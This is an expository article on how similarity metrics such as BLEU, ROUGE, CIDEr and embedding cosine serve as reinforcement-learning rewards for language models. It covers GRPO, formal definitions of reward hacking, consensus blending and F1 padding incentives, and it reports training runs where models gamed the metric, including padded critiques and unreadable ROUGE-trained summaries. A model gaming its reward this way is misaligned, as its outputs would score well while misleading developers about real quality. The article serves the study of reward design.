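# Similarity metrics as reward signals and how they are gamed

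## What a similarity reward is and what counts as gaming it

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program scores it with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely. A similarity reward measures how close the output is to a reference, which may be a human translation, a caption, a list of facts or a goal described in words. Researchers have trained translation, captioning and summarisation systems on such rewards since the mid-2010s. Since 2025, developers of large language models have returned to them for tasks where no program can check the answer.

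Closeness to a reference is only a proxy for quality. A bad translation can share more words with the reference than a good one does. Training on the score can therefore lead to gaming, where the reward rises while quality falls or stays flat. Many papers call this reward hacking.

### One translation through the training loop

Suppose a model is being trained to translate the German sentence "Der Zug hatte wegen Schnee zwei Stunden Verspätung", and the reference is a human translation, "The train was two hours late because of snow." The model is the policy, a rule that gives every possible English sentence some probability of being the output. A training step starts by drawing several outputs according to those probabilities, here four. A program then scores each output against the reference. In this example, the score is the share of the output's pairs of adjacent words that also occur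 in the reference. This is a simplified version of BLEU, the classic translation metric, which counts runs of one to four words and penalises short outputs.

| Sampled output | Word pairs found in the reference | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train was two hours late because of the snow. | 7 of 9 | 0.78 | +1.05 |
| The train was two hours early because of snow. | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.93 |
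| Snow delayed the train by two hours. | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | −0.82 |
| The train had two hours of delay from snow. | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | −1.17 |

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In this group, a sentence that reverses the meaning gains almost as much probability as the best translation, while a good paraphrase becomes less likely.

REINFORCE, the oldest training algorithm in use for text, adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of each sampled output, multiplied by that output's reward minus a baseline. The reward is only a multiplier, so it doesn't have to be differentiable, and a word-counting program works as well as a neural network. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the sampled output. Because the probabilities of all outputs always sum to one, the baseline doesn't change the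 average update; it only makes the updates less noisy. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) uses the score of the model's test-time output as the baseline.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, takes its baseline from the other samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of PPO, an algorithm that needs a second network of about the policy's own size to estimate the baseline. If m is the mean reward of the outputs sampled for one prompt and s is their standard deviation, output i with reward rᵢ receives the advantage

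Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

In the table, m is 0.53 and s is 0.24. The group is usually larger than four. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, while *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used eight to train language models to translate between English and Chinese. GRPO also clips each update, so moving an output's probability beyond a set ratio in a single step brings no further gain.

Only comparisons within the group count, so adding 0.2 to every score would change nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation also stretches small differences. In a group of two, the better output gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.5 or by 0.001. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*,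 Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to keep noise from dominating when a group's rewards are nearly equal, which they saw happen late in training. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division instead. With a similarity reward, the stretching means that trivial differences in wording can still determine which samples are reinforced, even when all of them have the right meaning.

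Finally, a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving its output probabilities away from those of a starting model. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength. Developers use it to limit over-optimisation of the reward and, in the translation work of Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, while Feng and colleagues set it to zero and found that the penalty kept the model from exploring responses of different lengths. The penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, so it is the same for a better translation as for an equally distant worse one.

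### Exact-answer checks and preference models

The same loop works with other kinds of reward. For mathematics, the reward is usually an exact-answer check, which gives 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Such a check would give all four translations above a 0, because none of them matches the reference word for word. Every advantage would then be zero, and the model would learn nothing. Feng and colleagues say they use a graded score because translation often has no single correct output. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) argues more generally that GRPO suits open-ended tasks because it can learn from scores on a spectrum.

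Similarity rewards differ less from correctness checks than they seem to. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, observes that even for mathematics, model-based checking largely amounts to matching the generated answer against the known one. A similarity reward also gives partial credit, so its designer has to decide what counts as close. A metric that counts matching word pairs treats replacing "early" with "late" as a one-word change, even though it reverses the meaning. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) instead uses a network to turn the output and the reference into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the texts. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, set to zero below a threshold and rescaled above it.

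A preference reward model works without a reference. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a network to predict the choice from the prompt and the answers alone. This works for tasks that have no reference answer, but it requires many human judgments and a large network that must run at every training step. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that computing BLEU could be up to 48 times faster than running a reward model with 8 billion parameters. A designer can also read the reference to see what a similarity reward favors on a given prompt, whereas a reward model's standard is encoded in its weights. The two families overlap. COMET, a translation metric, is a network trained on human ratings, but it counts as a similarity reward because it also uses a reference.

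### Why people train on metrics

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) addressed two mismatches between how text generators were trained and how they were used and judged. Models learned to predict the next word of a human-written text, but in use they had to continue their own words, so early errors piled up. The paper calls this exposure bias. Developers also trained models word by word but judged the finished text by BLEU or by ROUGE, a summarisation metric based on how much of the reference the output recovers. Training on the model's own outputs, with the evaluation metric as reward, addressed both problems. Because a random search through all possible sentences would never succeed, Ranzato's group started from a conventionally trained model.

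Rennie and colleagues trained a captioning system on CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) with those of several human captions, and raised the best CIDEr score on the MSCOCO benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7. Because CIDEr was both the reward and the measure of success, the gain shows that the optimisation worked but not how much better the captions were.

According to Gehrmann, models trained on word overlap produced non-fluent text that maximised the score, and researchers responded with mixed training objectives and metrics based on meaning. Preference reward models developed separately, first for games and robotics in 2017 and then for summarisation in 2020, and became the usual source of reward for language models. Their developers made little use of the findings from research on metrics.

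Metric rewards came back in 2025 because exact-answer checks had worked so well for mathematics and code but couldn't score a translation or a letter of advice. Good references had also become easy to produce, since strong language models can write them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the usual objections: many instructions have no single right answer, one reference may not capture everything people want from a response, and n-gram matching is easy to game. Their models trained with BLEU still performed about as well as models trained with a reward model. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, found that BLEU did clearly worse than a reward model, and they got better results with a reward that checks for key terms and stylistic features taken from the references. Both groups used references, but their results leave it unsettled whether plain BLEU can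 match a reward model.

### When a reward counts as gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Call the reward used in training the proxy and the quality that people actually want the true reward. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. The proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

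J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score but makes the output worse. For example, in the table above, a policy that always answers "The train was two hours early because of snow" scores 0.75, and one that always answers "Snow delayed the train by two hours" scores 0.33, though any reader who knows German would rank the second answer higher.

The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If the robot can also choose at random, reversals are possible again. Cleaning only the attic every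 time then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time (1 against 0.9), but it is worth less (1 against 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies as the true reward does. Language models sample their outputs at random, so every imperfect similarity metric is hackable. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to language models, taking the averages over prompts and responses.

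Nearly every metric counts as hackable, so the label doesn't help anyone choose between them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the condition as too restrictive. It asks for a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal, and that says how low the true reward must fall before it counts as hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments in which optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

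The definition becomes useful when π and π′ are two stages of the same training run. Gaming has occurred if the later stage has higher reward and lower quality. Skalse's group describe a pattern in which both rise at first, then quality collapses while the reward keeps rising. The strict inequality excludes runs in which the reward rises but quality stays flat. Those should count as gaming too, because the designer mistakes the rising score for progress.

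### Two tests for a metric used as a reward

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, set two criteria for a captioning metric. Captions that people consider good should score high, and people should consider high-scoring captions good. They found that SPICE, a metric that compares the facts in two captions, failed the second criterion. Its scores follow human ratings well, but training on it produced long, repetitive sentences.

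The word-pair score fails on both counts. "Snow delayed the train by two hours" is a good translation but scores low, so training steers the policy away from it. This reduces variety and slows learning, but the policy could still end up producing good translations if all the highest-scoring outputs were good. The sentence with "early" is a bad translation but scores high, so training steers the policy towards sentences like it.

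Researchers usually check a metric by collecting outputs from existing systems, asking people to rate them, and computing how closely the metric's scores follow the ratings. For those outputs, this tests both whether good outputs score high and whether high-scoring outputs are good. But existing systems mostly write ordinary text, so the sample contains very few outputs that score high for bad reasons. Good agreement therefore shows mainly that good outputs of a familiar kind score high, and gives little evidence that high-scoring outputs in general are good.

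A metric can agree with human preferences fairly often and still be a bad reward, as data from Chang and colleagues show. On about 900 pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU with five references picked the answer that people preferred in 74.2% of cases, not far below two strong reward models at 76.7% and 77.6%. Always picking the longer answer reached 65.1%. Length therefore looks like a passable metric by this check, but training on it alone would give the highest reward to the longest text that the model can produce. BLEU's agreement also depends on the references, and it fell to 60.9%, below that of length, with a single reference written by a very small model.

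Measuring a metric's agreement with human ratings is least likely to reveal flaws that affect only rare outputs. Suppose one output in a thousand is of a worthless kind that scores far above the rest. Among 1,000 rated outputs, it appears in only 0.2% of pairwise comparisons, so it can lower the metric's agreement with people by at most 0.2 percentage points. In training with eight samples per prompt, such an output appears in about one of every 125 groups. If the other seven samples score alike, its advantage is 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. One pass over 13,130 sentences, the size of the training set Feng and colleagues used, would produce about a hundred such outputs even if their probability stayed the same, and each of those updates increases it.

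## Working out which output the reward likes best

The first step in designing a similarity reward is to work out which policy would earn the highest possible average reward, however strange its outputs. Training rarely reaches this policy, but it moves in that direction, and a bad optimum is much easier to find on paper than in a training run.

The policy sees the prompt but not the reference. Suppose that several references would be plausible, that reference r turns up with probability P(r), and that s(y, r) is the similarity between output y and r. Then y earns on average

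R(y) = Σ P(r) · s(y, r)

A policy's reward is the average of R(y) over the outputs it samples. This average can't exceed the highest R(y), so the optimal policy gives the highest-scoring output every time. A KL penalty of strength β makes the optimum less extreme. The optimal policy then multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(R(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. *DeepSeekMath* uses a β of 0.04. At that value, an output that scores 0.1 higher than another still becomes about 12 times more likely relative to it than it was at the start, ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards.

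### Changes that leave the score alone

An invariance of a metric is a change to the output that doesn't affect the score. For example, if the reference is "The train was two hours late because of snow", the word-pair score is 0.25 for "The train had two hours of delay from snow", "The train had two hours of cheese from snow" and "Two hours had the train of delay from snow". Cosine similarity also has invariances, because it gives the same score to any two texts whose embeddings point in the same direction.

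Designers want the reward to ignore some changes, such as replacing "because of" with "owing to" in a translation. But when a change matters to a reader and doesn't affect the score, the reward doesn't discourage the policy from making it.

Training can widen the gap between two outputs that earn the same reward. Suppose a policy stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible output. Two outputs, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, each earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The expected update to a logit is the output's probability times its reward above the average, which is 0.18 for the first output and 0.06 for the second. After one step of size 1, the first output is 3.4 times as likely as the second, up from 3 times. If the more common output contains an error that the metric does not penalize, the error becomes more frequent. A KL penalty counteracts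 this, since under the formula above two outputs with equal rewards keep their starting ratio.

The score is nearly invariant to some changes. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia, 2020) changed every "woman" to "man" in human captions of photographs and scored the result against other human captions. BLEU fell from 19.96 to 19.63 and CIDEr from 0.896 to 0.889. BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual words, fell from 0.551 to 0.549. Replacing every "a" with a placeholder for an unknown word cut BLEU to 9.20. The word "a" makes up 16.7% of the words in the captions, compared with 0.54% for "woman".

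These are averages over a whole test set. The error lowers the score more on a single photograph of a woman, and GRPO compares outputs for the same photograph, so training would still provide some signal against the error. But it would reinforce the error whenever the resulting gain in common words raised the score by slightly more than the error lowered it.

### The consensus output

When several different references are plausible, the output with the highest average similarity may resemble none of them closely. This is the consensus output. For cosine similarity, we can derive it exactly. Let r₁, …, rₙ be the embeddings of n equally likely references, each scaled to length 1, and let m be their mean. An output whose embedding is the unit vector u has average cosine similarity

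(u·r₁ + … + u·rₙ) / n = u·m

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, u·m is at most the length of u times the length of m, with equality when the two vectors point the same way. Since u has length 1, the best output points in the direction of the mean m, and its score is the length of m. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) give this derivation in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* and use it to find a nonsense text that outscores human captions on many unrelated photographs. They also show that minimising the average squared distance leads to the mean.

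If two references at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are equally likely, an output that matches the first scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.50. The blend (0.71, 0.71) scores 0.71 against either. With four equally likely references at right angles to each other, matching one scores 0.25 on average, while an equal blend of all four scores 0.50.

The advantage of blending shrinks as the references become more alike. If two equally likely references have a cosine similarity of 0.8, outputting either one scores 0.90, while the blend scores 0.95. The advantage also shrinks when one reference is much more likely than the other. If the references are at right angles and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, outputting the likelier one scores 0.90, and the best blend scores 0.91. These calculations assume that some text has the blended embedding, which may not be true. Even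 if none does, training can still move towards the text whose embedding is nearest.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding applies the same rule when a trained model generates text. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) explains that the risk of an output is its expected error. No program can average over all possible texts, so the method draws many outputs from the model, measures how similar each is to the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes this output as the medoid, the most central point in the sample. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out that the rule becomes majority voting if similarity means an exact match. A similarity reward trains the policy to make this choice directly, with human references in place of the model's own samples.

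The output most similar to the others in its group is often a good one. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) trained models with GRPO and no references. Each output's reward was its average similarity to the outputs in its group, measured by BLEURT. On translation from English into three languages, the average score on COMET, which was not used in training, rose from 0.616 to 0.719. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with 32 samples per sentence reached 0.711, and GRPO with random rewards reached 0.638. Translations of the same sentence mostly share a meaning, so the one closest to the rest tends to lack their individual errors. However, Ichihara and colleagues relied mainly on automatic metrics, and they warn that training may pass the metric's flaws on to the policy.

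For open-ended prompts, the consensus tends to be bland. If half the references recommend risotto for dinner and half recommend grilled fish, the safest answer is a vague remark about cooking something nice. Caglayan and colleagues looked for the single sentence that would score best when used as the answer to every item in a test set. For a set of everyday dialogues, it was "Where do you want to go?", which scored 10.9 on METEOR, a metric that counts synonyms as well as exact matches. A trained baseline scored 9.7 and the best system 11.1. For a set of short videos, "A man is playing" scored 30.6 BLEU, compared with 47.9 for the best system.

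Individual human writers also score lower than the consensus. When Caglayan and colleagues scored human captions of photographs against other people's captions, CIDEr averaged 0.88, while a captioning model's output got 1.05. A person describes what strikes them about a photograph, and others may mention something else, so a model that writes what most people would mention is closer to the captions as a group.

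A designer can use minimum Bayes risk decoding to look for such preferences before training. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET to choose among sampled translations between English and German. The chosen translations showed that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Training COMET further on synthetic examples did not fully remove this weakness.

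### Scoring against the closest reference

If a prompt has several references, the designer can score the output against only the most similar one. In the example with two references at right angles, an output matching either one then scores 1.00 and the blend still scores 0.71, so the blend no longer scores highest. According to Caglayan and colleagues, METEOR uses the best-matching reference, while CIDEr averages cosine similarities over all of them. CIDEr therefore favours the consensus even when all the references are available.

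Scoring an output by its closest reference works well only if the references cover the valid answers. With one reference per prompt, the reward again depends on which valid answer that reference happens to be. Suppose there are two valid answers at right angles and two references, each drawn at random from those answers. Half the time both references are the same. Always giving one answer then scores 0.75 on average, and an even blend scores 0.71. A lopsided blend, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.32 to the two answers, does best at 0.79. The incentive to hedge is weaker but doesn't disappear until the references include every valid answer.

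Scoring an output only against its closest reference also makes a faulty reference more harmful. If one of five references is faulty, an output that copies it gets full marks overall, whereas under averaging it would get full marks only on that reference.

### Rewarding differences among samples

Even with perfect coverage, a policy that repeats one valid answer forever earns the maximum. A designer who wants outputs as varied as the references needs a reward that also depends on the policy's other samples. The energy score does this. For a policy whose samples are x and x′ and a reference y, it is

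S = E‖x − x′‖^α − 2 E‖x − y‖^α

where E is the average over independent samples and α lies between 0 and 2. The first term rewards distance between samples, and the second penalises distance from the reference. The score is strictly proper, meaning that only a policy with exactly the same distribution as the references attains the highest expected score.

In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) fine-tune language models with a similarity-based version. Each sample's reward is twice its similarity to the reference, minus twice its average similarity to the other samples for the same prompt. Suppose two answers are equally common among the references, but the policy gives one of them 80% of the time. That answer earns 2 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.6 on average and the other earns 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = +0.6, so training moves the policy towards an even split. In contrast,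 Ichihara and colleagues reward similarity to the other samples, which pushes the policy towards a single output.

The table compares four policies when the reference is (1, 0, 0) half the time and (0, 1, 0) the other half. The similarity version of the score is twice the first column minus the second.

| Policy | Similarity to the reference | Similarity between its samples | Similarity version | Energy score, α = 1 |
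|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one reference | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.41 |
| Always the blend | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | −1.53 |
| Each reference half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) or (0.5, 0.5, −0.71), half the time each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.29 |

A plain similarity reward ranks the blend first. Under both scores on the right, the policy that outputs each reference half the time comes first, but in the similarity version it ties with a policy that never outputs either reference. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity amounts to squared distance, or α = 2. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) notes that at this exponent a policy only has to match the mean of the references. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that their score is strictly proper only if the embeddings are rich enough for equal means to imply equal distributions,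 and they suppose that their very long embeddings come close. Using α = 1 breaks the tie. Neither version can distinguish texts that have the same embedding, so both keep the metric's invariances.

In translation experiments with a model of about a billion parameters, Jelassi and colleagues compared their method with training on BLEU, applying each after ordinary fine-tuning. The BLEU-trained model had the higher BLEU for a single output, 0.195 against 0.185. When the researchers drew 16 translations of each sentence and kept the best, their method scored higher, 0.286 against 0.269. Ordinary fine-tuning alone reached 0.280. Extra samples helped the BLEU-trained model less, as one would expect if its samples had become alike.

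That comparison changes both the similarity measure and the diversity term. In a second experiment, Jelassi and colleagues changed only the diversity term, either halving it or removing it to leave a plain similarity reward. Without ordinary next-word training alongside, both changes made the model's cross-entropy diverge, while with the full term it fell steadily. Cross-entropy is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to human text. Adding some next-word training stabilised the weaker versions. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters and trained on short continuations, so they don't show how the method behaves on answers several pages long.

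Other developers train on the energy score itself. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict a single vector that stands for four tokens (words or pieces of words). The model can't compute the usual likelihood, so the energy score replaces it. It performed about as well as strong conventional models with less compute. *ESP* (2026) applies the score to a policy that generates actions. Blending is a more obvious mistake there, since averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with a path to the right gives a path that hits it.

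Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained a language model to sample from distributions described in the prompt, such as a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. Under GRPO, scoring the whole group of samples on how well it matches the target teaches the model nothing, because every sample gets the same reward. They instead rewarded each sample by the target probability of its outcome minus that outcome's frequency among the other samples. For the coin, training lowered the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%.

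Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, slightly favours fewer outcomes. Arabi and colleagues prove that, for a group of G samples, this changes the optimal probability of any set of outcomes by at most 1/(G − 2). The bound is 0.016 for 64 samples but 0.17 for eight, so small groups may give noticeably less variety than the target. Raising the sampling temperature is a poor substitute for such a reward. *MaD-RL* (2026) found that temperature and bonuses for randomness can make the output more varied, but only at the level of tokens and only towards a uniform distribution.

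*Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) offers a check for training on the energy score with α = 1. At the optimum, the average distance between two samples equals the average distance from a sample to the reference. If the samples are much closer to each other than to the references, the policy's answers still vary too little.

A policy that matches the whole distribution also reproduces its errors. If a tenth of the references are wrong, the ideal policy under the energy score is wrong a tenth of the time, whereas the consensus might omit those errors. For translation or factual answers, where one good output is enough, the consensus is usually the better target. The diversity term is worth the extra samples it needs when the references differ for good reasons, as in dialogue, stories or simulated survey answers.

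### Precision, recall and F1

Similarity also depends on the direction of comparison. Precision is the share of the output's content that the reference supports. Recall is the share of the reference's content that appears in the output. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

Suppose a reference lists 10 facts. Output A makes 6 statements, all correct. Output B makes 40 statements, 9 correct and 31 wrong.

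| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 6 statements, 6 correct | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B: 40 statements, 9 correct | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Recall ranks B higher, though most of B is false. An extra statement can raise recall but never lower it, so a perfect optimiser would state everything that might be in the reference. A model trained to write critiques has padded its output in much this way. Precision instead favours stating only the one fact the policy rates most likely to be correct. That output has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18.

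Existing metrics tend to favor either precision or recall. Caglayan and colleagues class METEOR and ROUGE-L as recall-based. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in order. BLEU measures precision, and without its length penalty, an output of a few safe words would score best. BERTScore can report an F-score, which combines the two.

F1 rules out both extremes but still rewards guessing. With C correct statements out of N, and M facts in the reference, F1 equals 2C / (N + M). Adding a statement that is correct with probability p changes the expected value to 2(C + p) / (N + M + 1), which is higher whenever p is greater than C / (N + M), or half the current F1. For output A the threshold is 0.375, so adding a seventh statement with a 40% chance of being correct would raise the expected reward, even though the statement is more likely false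 than true. A weaker policy has a lower F1 and therefore a lower threshold. Output B has an F1 of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.18, so even a statement with a 20% chance of being correct would raise its expected reward.

If false statements do real harm, the designer can give precision more weight. The general F-score is (1 + b²)C / (N + b²M), where I write the parameter as b to distinguish it from the KL coefficient. Setting b to 0.5 raises output A's threshold from 0.375 to 0.71. Requiring a fixed number of statements removes the incentive to pad. When N and M are the same for every output, precision, recall and F1 depend only on C, so they rank the outputs identically.

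## Rewarding word overlap: BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr

BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr compare the n-grams in an output with those in one or more references. Researchers built them to evaluate finished systems, and the designers of BLEU and CIDEr added safeguards against some kinds of undeserved high scores. When others used the metrics as rewards in the 2010s, scores rose, but in several documented cases the text got no better or became clearly worse. A 2025 experiment that used BLEU as a reward to train modern language models had much better results.

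### How BLEU works

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), defined the score as

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of the output's runs of n words that also occur in a reference. BP is the brevity penalty. If the output has c words and the reference closest to it in length has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

If the reference is "The train was two hours late because of snow" and the output is "The train was two hours early because of snow", the output matches 8 of 9 single words, 6 of 8 pairs, 4 of 7 triples and 2 of 6 runs of four. The product of these fractions is 0.127, and its fourth root is 0.60. Both sentences have nine words, so BP is 1 and the BLEU score is 0.60.

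How much an error lowers the score depends on its position, not on its meaning. The word "early" is in the middle of the sentence, so it breaks four of the six four-word runs, while an error in the last word breaks only one. "The train was two hours late because of rain" therefore scores 0.86, although it gives the wrong cause. The correct translation "The train was two hours late because of the snow" scores only 0.78.

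Papineni and colleagues built two safeguards into BLEU, clipping and a brevity penalty. Clipping credits a word only as often as it occurs in any single reference. In one of their examples, the output is "the the the the the the the" and one of the references is "The cat is on the mat". Every word of the output occurs in the reference, so ordinary precision is 7/7. But "the" occurs at most twice in any single reference, so clipping lowers the precision to 2/7. The brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs that are too short. In another example, the output is "of the" and the references have 16 to 18 words. Both words and the pair occur in the references, so precision is perfect, but the brevity penalty multiplies the score by exp(1 − 16/2), or about 0.0009.

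Recall would also penalise short outputs. Papineni and colleagues rejected it because BLEU allows several references, and a good translation uses only one of the possible wordings. If the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output "I always invariably perpetually do" contains every word from the references but is a worse translation than "I always do".

### From test sets to single sentences

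BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, and Papineni and colleagues note that it only has to match human judgment on average over that set. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses credit if all the references have "economy of East Asia", but mismatches in wording like this tend to cancel out when one compares systems. A reward has to score each output separately, so the same mismatch can determine which sample training reinforces.

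The geometric mean causes a further problem, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. "Snow delayed the train by two hours" shares no run of three words with the reference, so p₃ and p₄ are zero, and so is the score. Implementations avoid this by smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive values, but the score depends heavily on the method. The sentence scores 0.08 if the program counts a tenth of a match wherever there is none, and 0.24 if it adds 1 to both the matches and the total for each run length of two or more words.

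Google trained its 2016 translation system with a different reward, GLEU, which pools all runs of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. The table compares GLEU with unsmoothed BLEU and the F1 version of ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest shared word sequence.

| Output | BLEU | GLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train was two hours late because of the snow. | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
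| The train was two hours late because of rain. | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| The train was two hours early because of snow. | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| The train had two hours of delay from snow. | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Snow delayed the train by two hours. | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

GLEU and ROUGE-L can at least distinguish the two paraphrases from an unrelated sentence. But all three metrics rank both false translations above them.

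Computing a score for every sample used to slow training down. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) moved BLEU's counting to the graphics processor and cut the time to score 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens from 764 to 19 milliseconds. The program compares tokens, which are often only parts of words, so a run of four tokens can cover less text than four words. Filipek warns that the scores are not comparable between models that split text differently.

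### ROUGE, CIDEr and a version of CIDEr that is harder to game

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of metrics for summaries. The basic version, ROUGE-N, measures recall, which is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number in the reference. Recall suits summaries because a summary fails if it omits a main point. "Snow delayed the train by two hours" contains five of the reference's nine words, so its recall is 0.56. Because padding a summary can raise its recall, researchers either cut summaries to a fixed length before scoring them or combine recall with precision, as ROUGE-L does.

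CIDEr gives more weight to n-grams that are rare in the dataset. An n-gram's weight in a caption is its share of the caption's n-grams of that length, multiplied by

log(number of images / number of images with the n-gram in a reference)

CIDEr computes the cosine similarity between the n-gram weights in the output and those in each reference, then averages over references and over n-gram lengths one to four. In a dataset of 1,000 images, a word that occurs in the captions of 500 images gets a factor of 0.69, and one that occurs in the captions of ten gets 4.6. Each match contributes the product of the weights in the two captions, so matching the rare word, which might name an unusual object in the photograph, counts 44 times as much as matching the common one.

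*CIDEr* (2014) proposes a modified metric, CIDEr-D, in a section on "gameability". The original reduces words to their stems, so that "ride" matches "riding". CIDEr-D drops this step so that wrong word forms lose credit. The original could also give high scores to long captions that repeat high-confidence words. CIDEr-D therefore multiplies the score by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in word count between the output and the reference. A model could still repeat high-confidence words until the caption had the right length, so CIDEr-D also clips the counts, much as BLEU does. The rank correlation between CIDEr-D and the original is 0.94.

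CIDEr-D's length penalty works only for short texts, because it depends on the difference in word count between a text and its reference, not on the proportion. A caption that is two words too short keeps 95% of its score, but a description that is 20 words too short keeps 0.4%, even if the reference has 200 words. *CIDEr-R* (2021) reports that CIDEr-D does not work properly when captions are much longer than those in the MSCOCO dataset, and that it also does worse when there is only one reference or when lengths vary widely. CIDEr-D therefore needs to be modified before it is used to reward paragraph-length descriptions.

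### What early training runs produced

The first prominent warning came from Google's 2016 translation system. After ordinary next-word training, the engineers refined the model using GLEU as the reward, while continuing a small amount of next-word training. The BLEU score rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French. For English to German, it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development sentences.

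The engineers then combined eight English–French models and asked people to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6. Refinement raised the combined system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. An older, phrase-based system had a BLEU of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87, so the unrefined neural system had gained about 0.18 rating points over it per BLEU point. At that rate, refinement should have raised the rating by about 0.14. The engineers acknowledged that the sample may have been too small to show such a gain. They still left refinement out of their experiments on production data because they doubted that it improved anything except BLEU.

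Part of the BLEU gain came from better length and coverage. Before refinement, adjusting the search procedure to favor complete translations raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 31.4. After refinement, the same adjustments raised it only from 32.0 to 32.2. Training on the reward improved the model, but a simple decoding rule could provide much of the same gain.

Rewarding word overlap damaged summaries. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compared ordinary training, training on ROUGE-L alone and a weighted mixture of the two. Five people rated each of 100 news summaries from 1 to 10.

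| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

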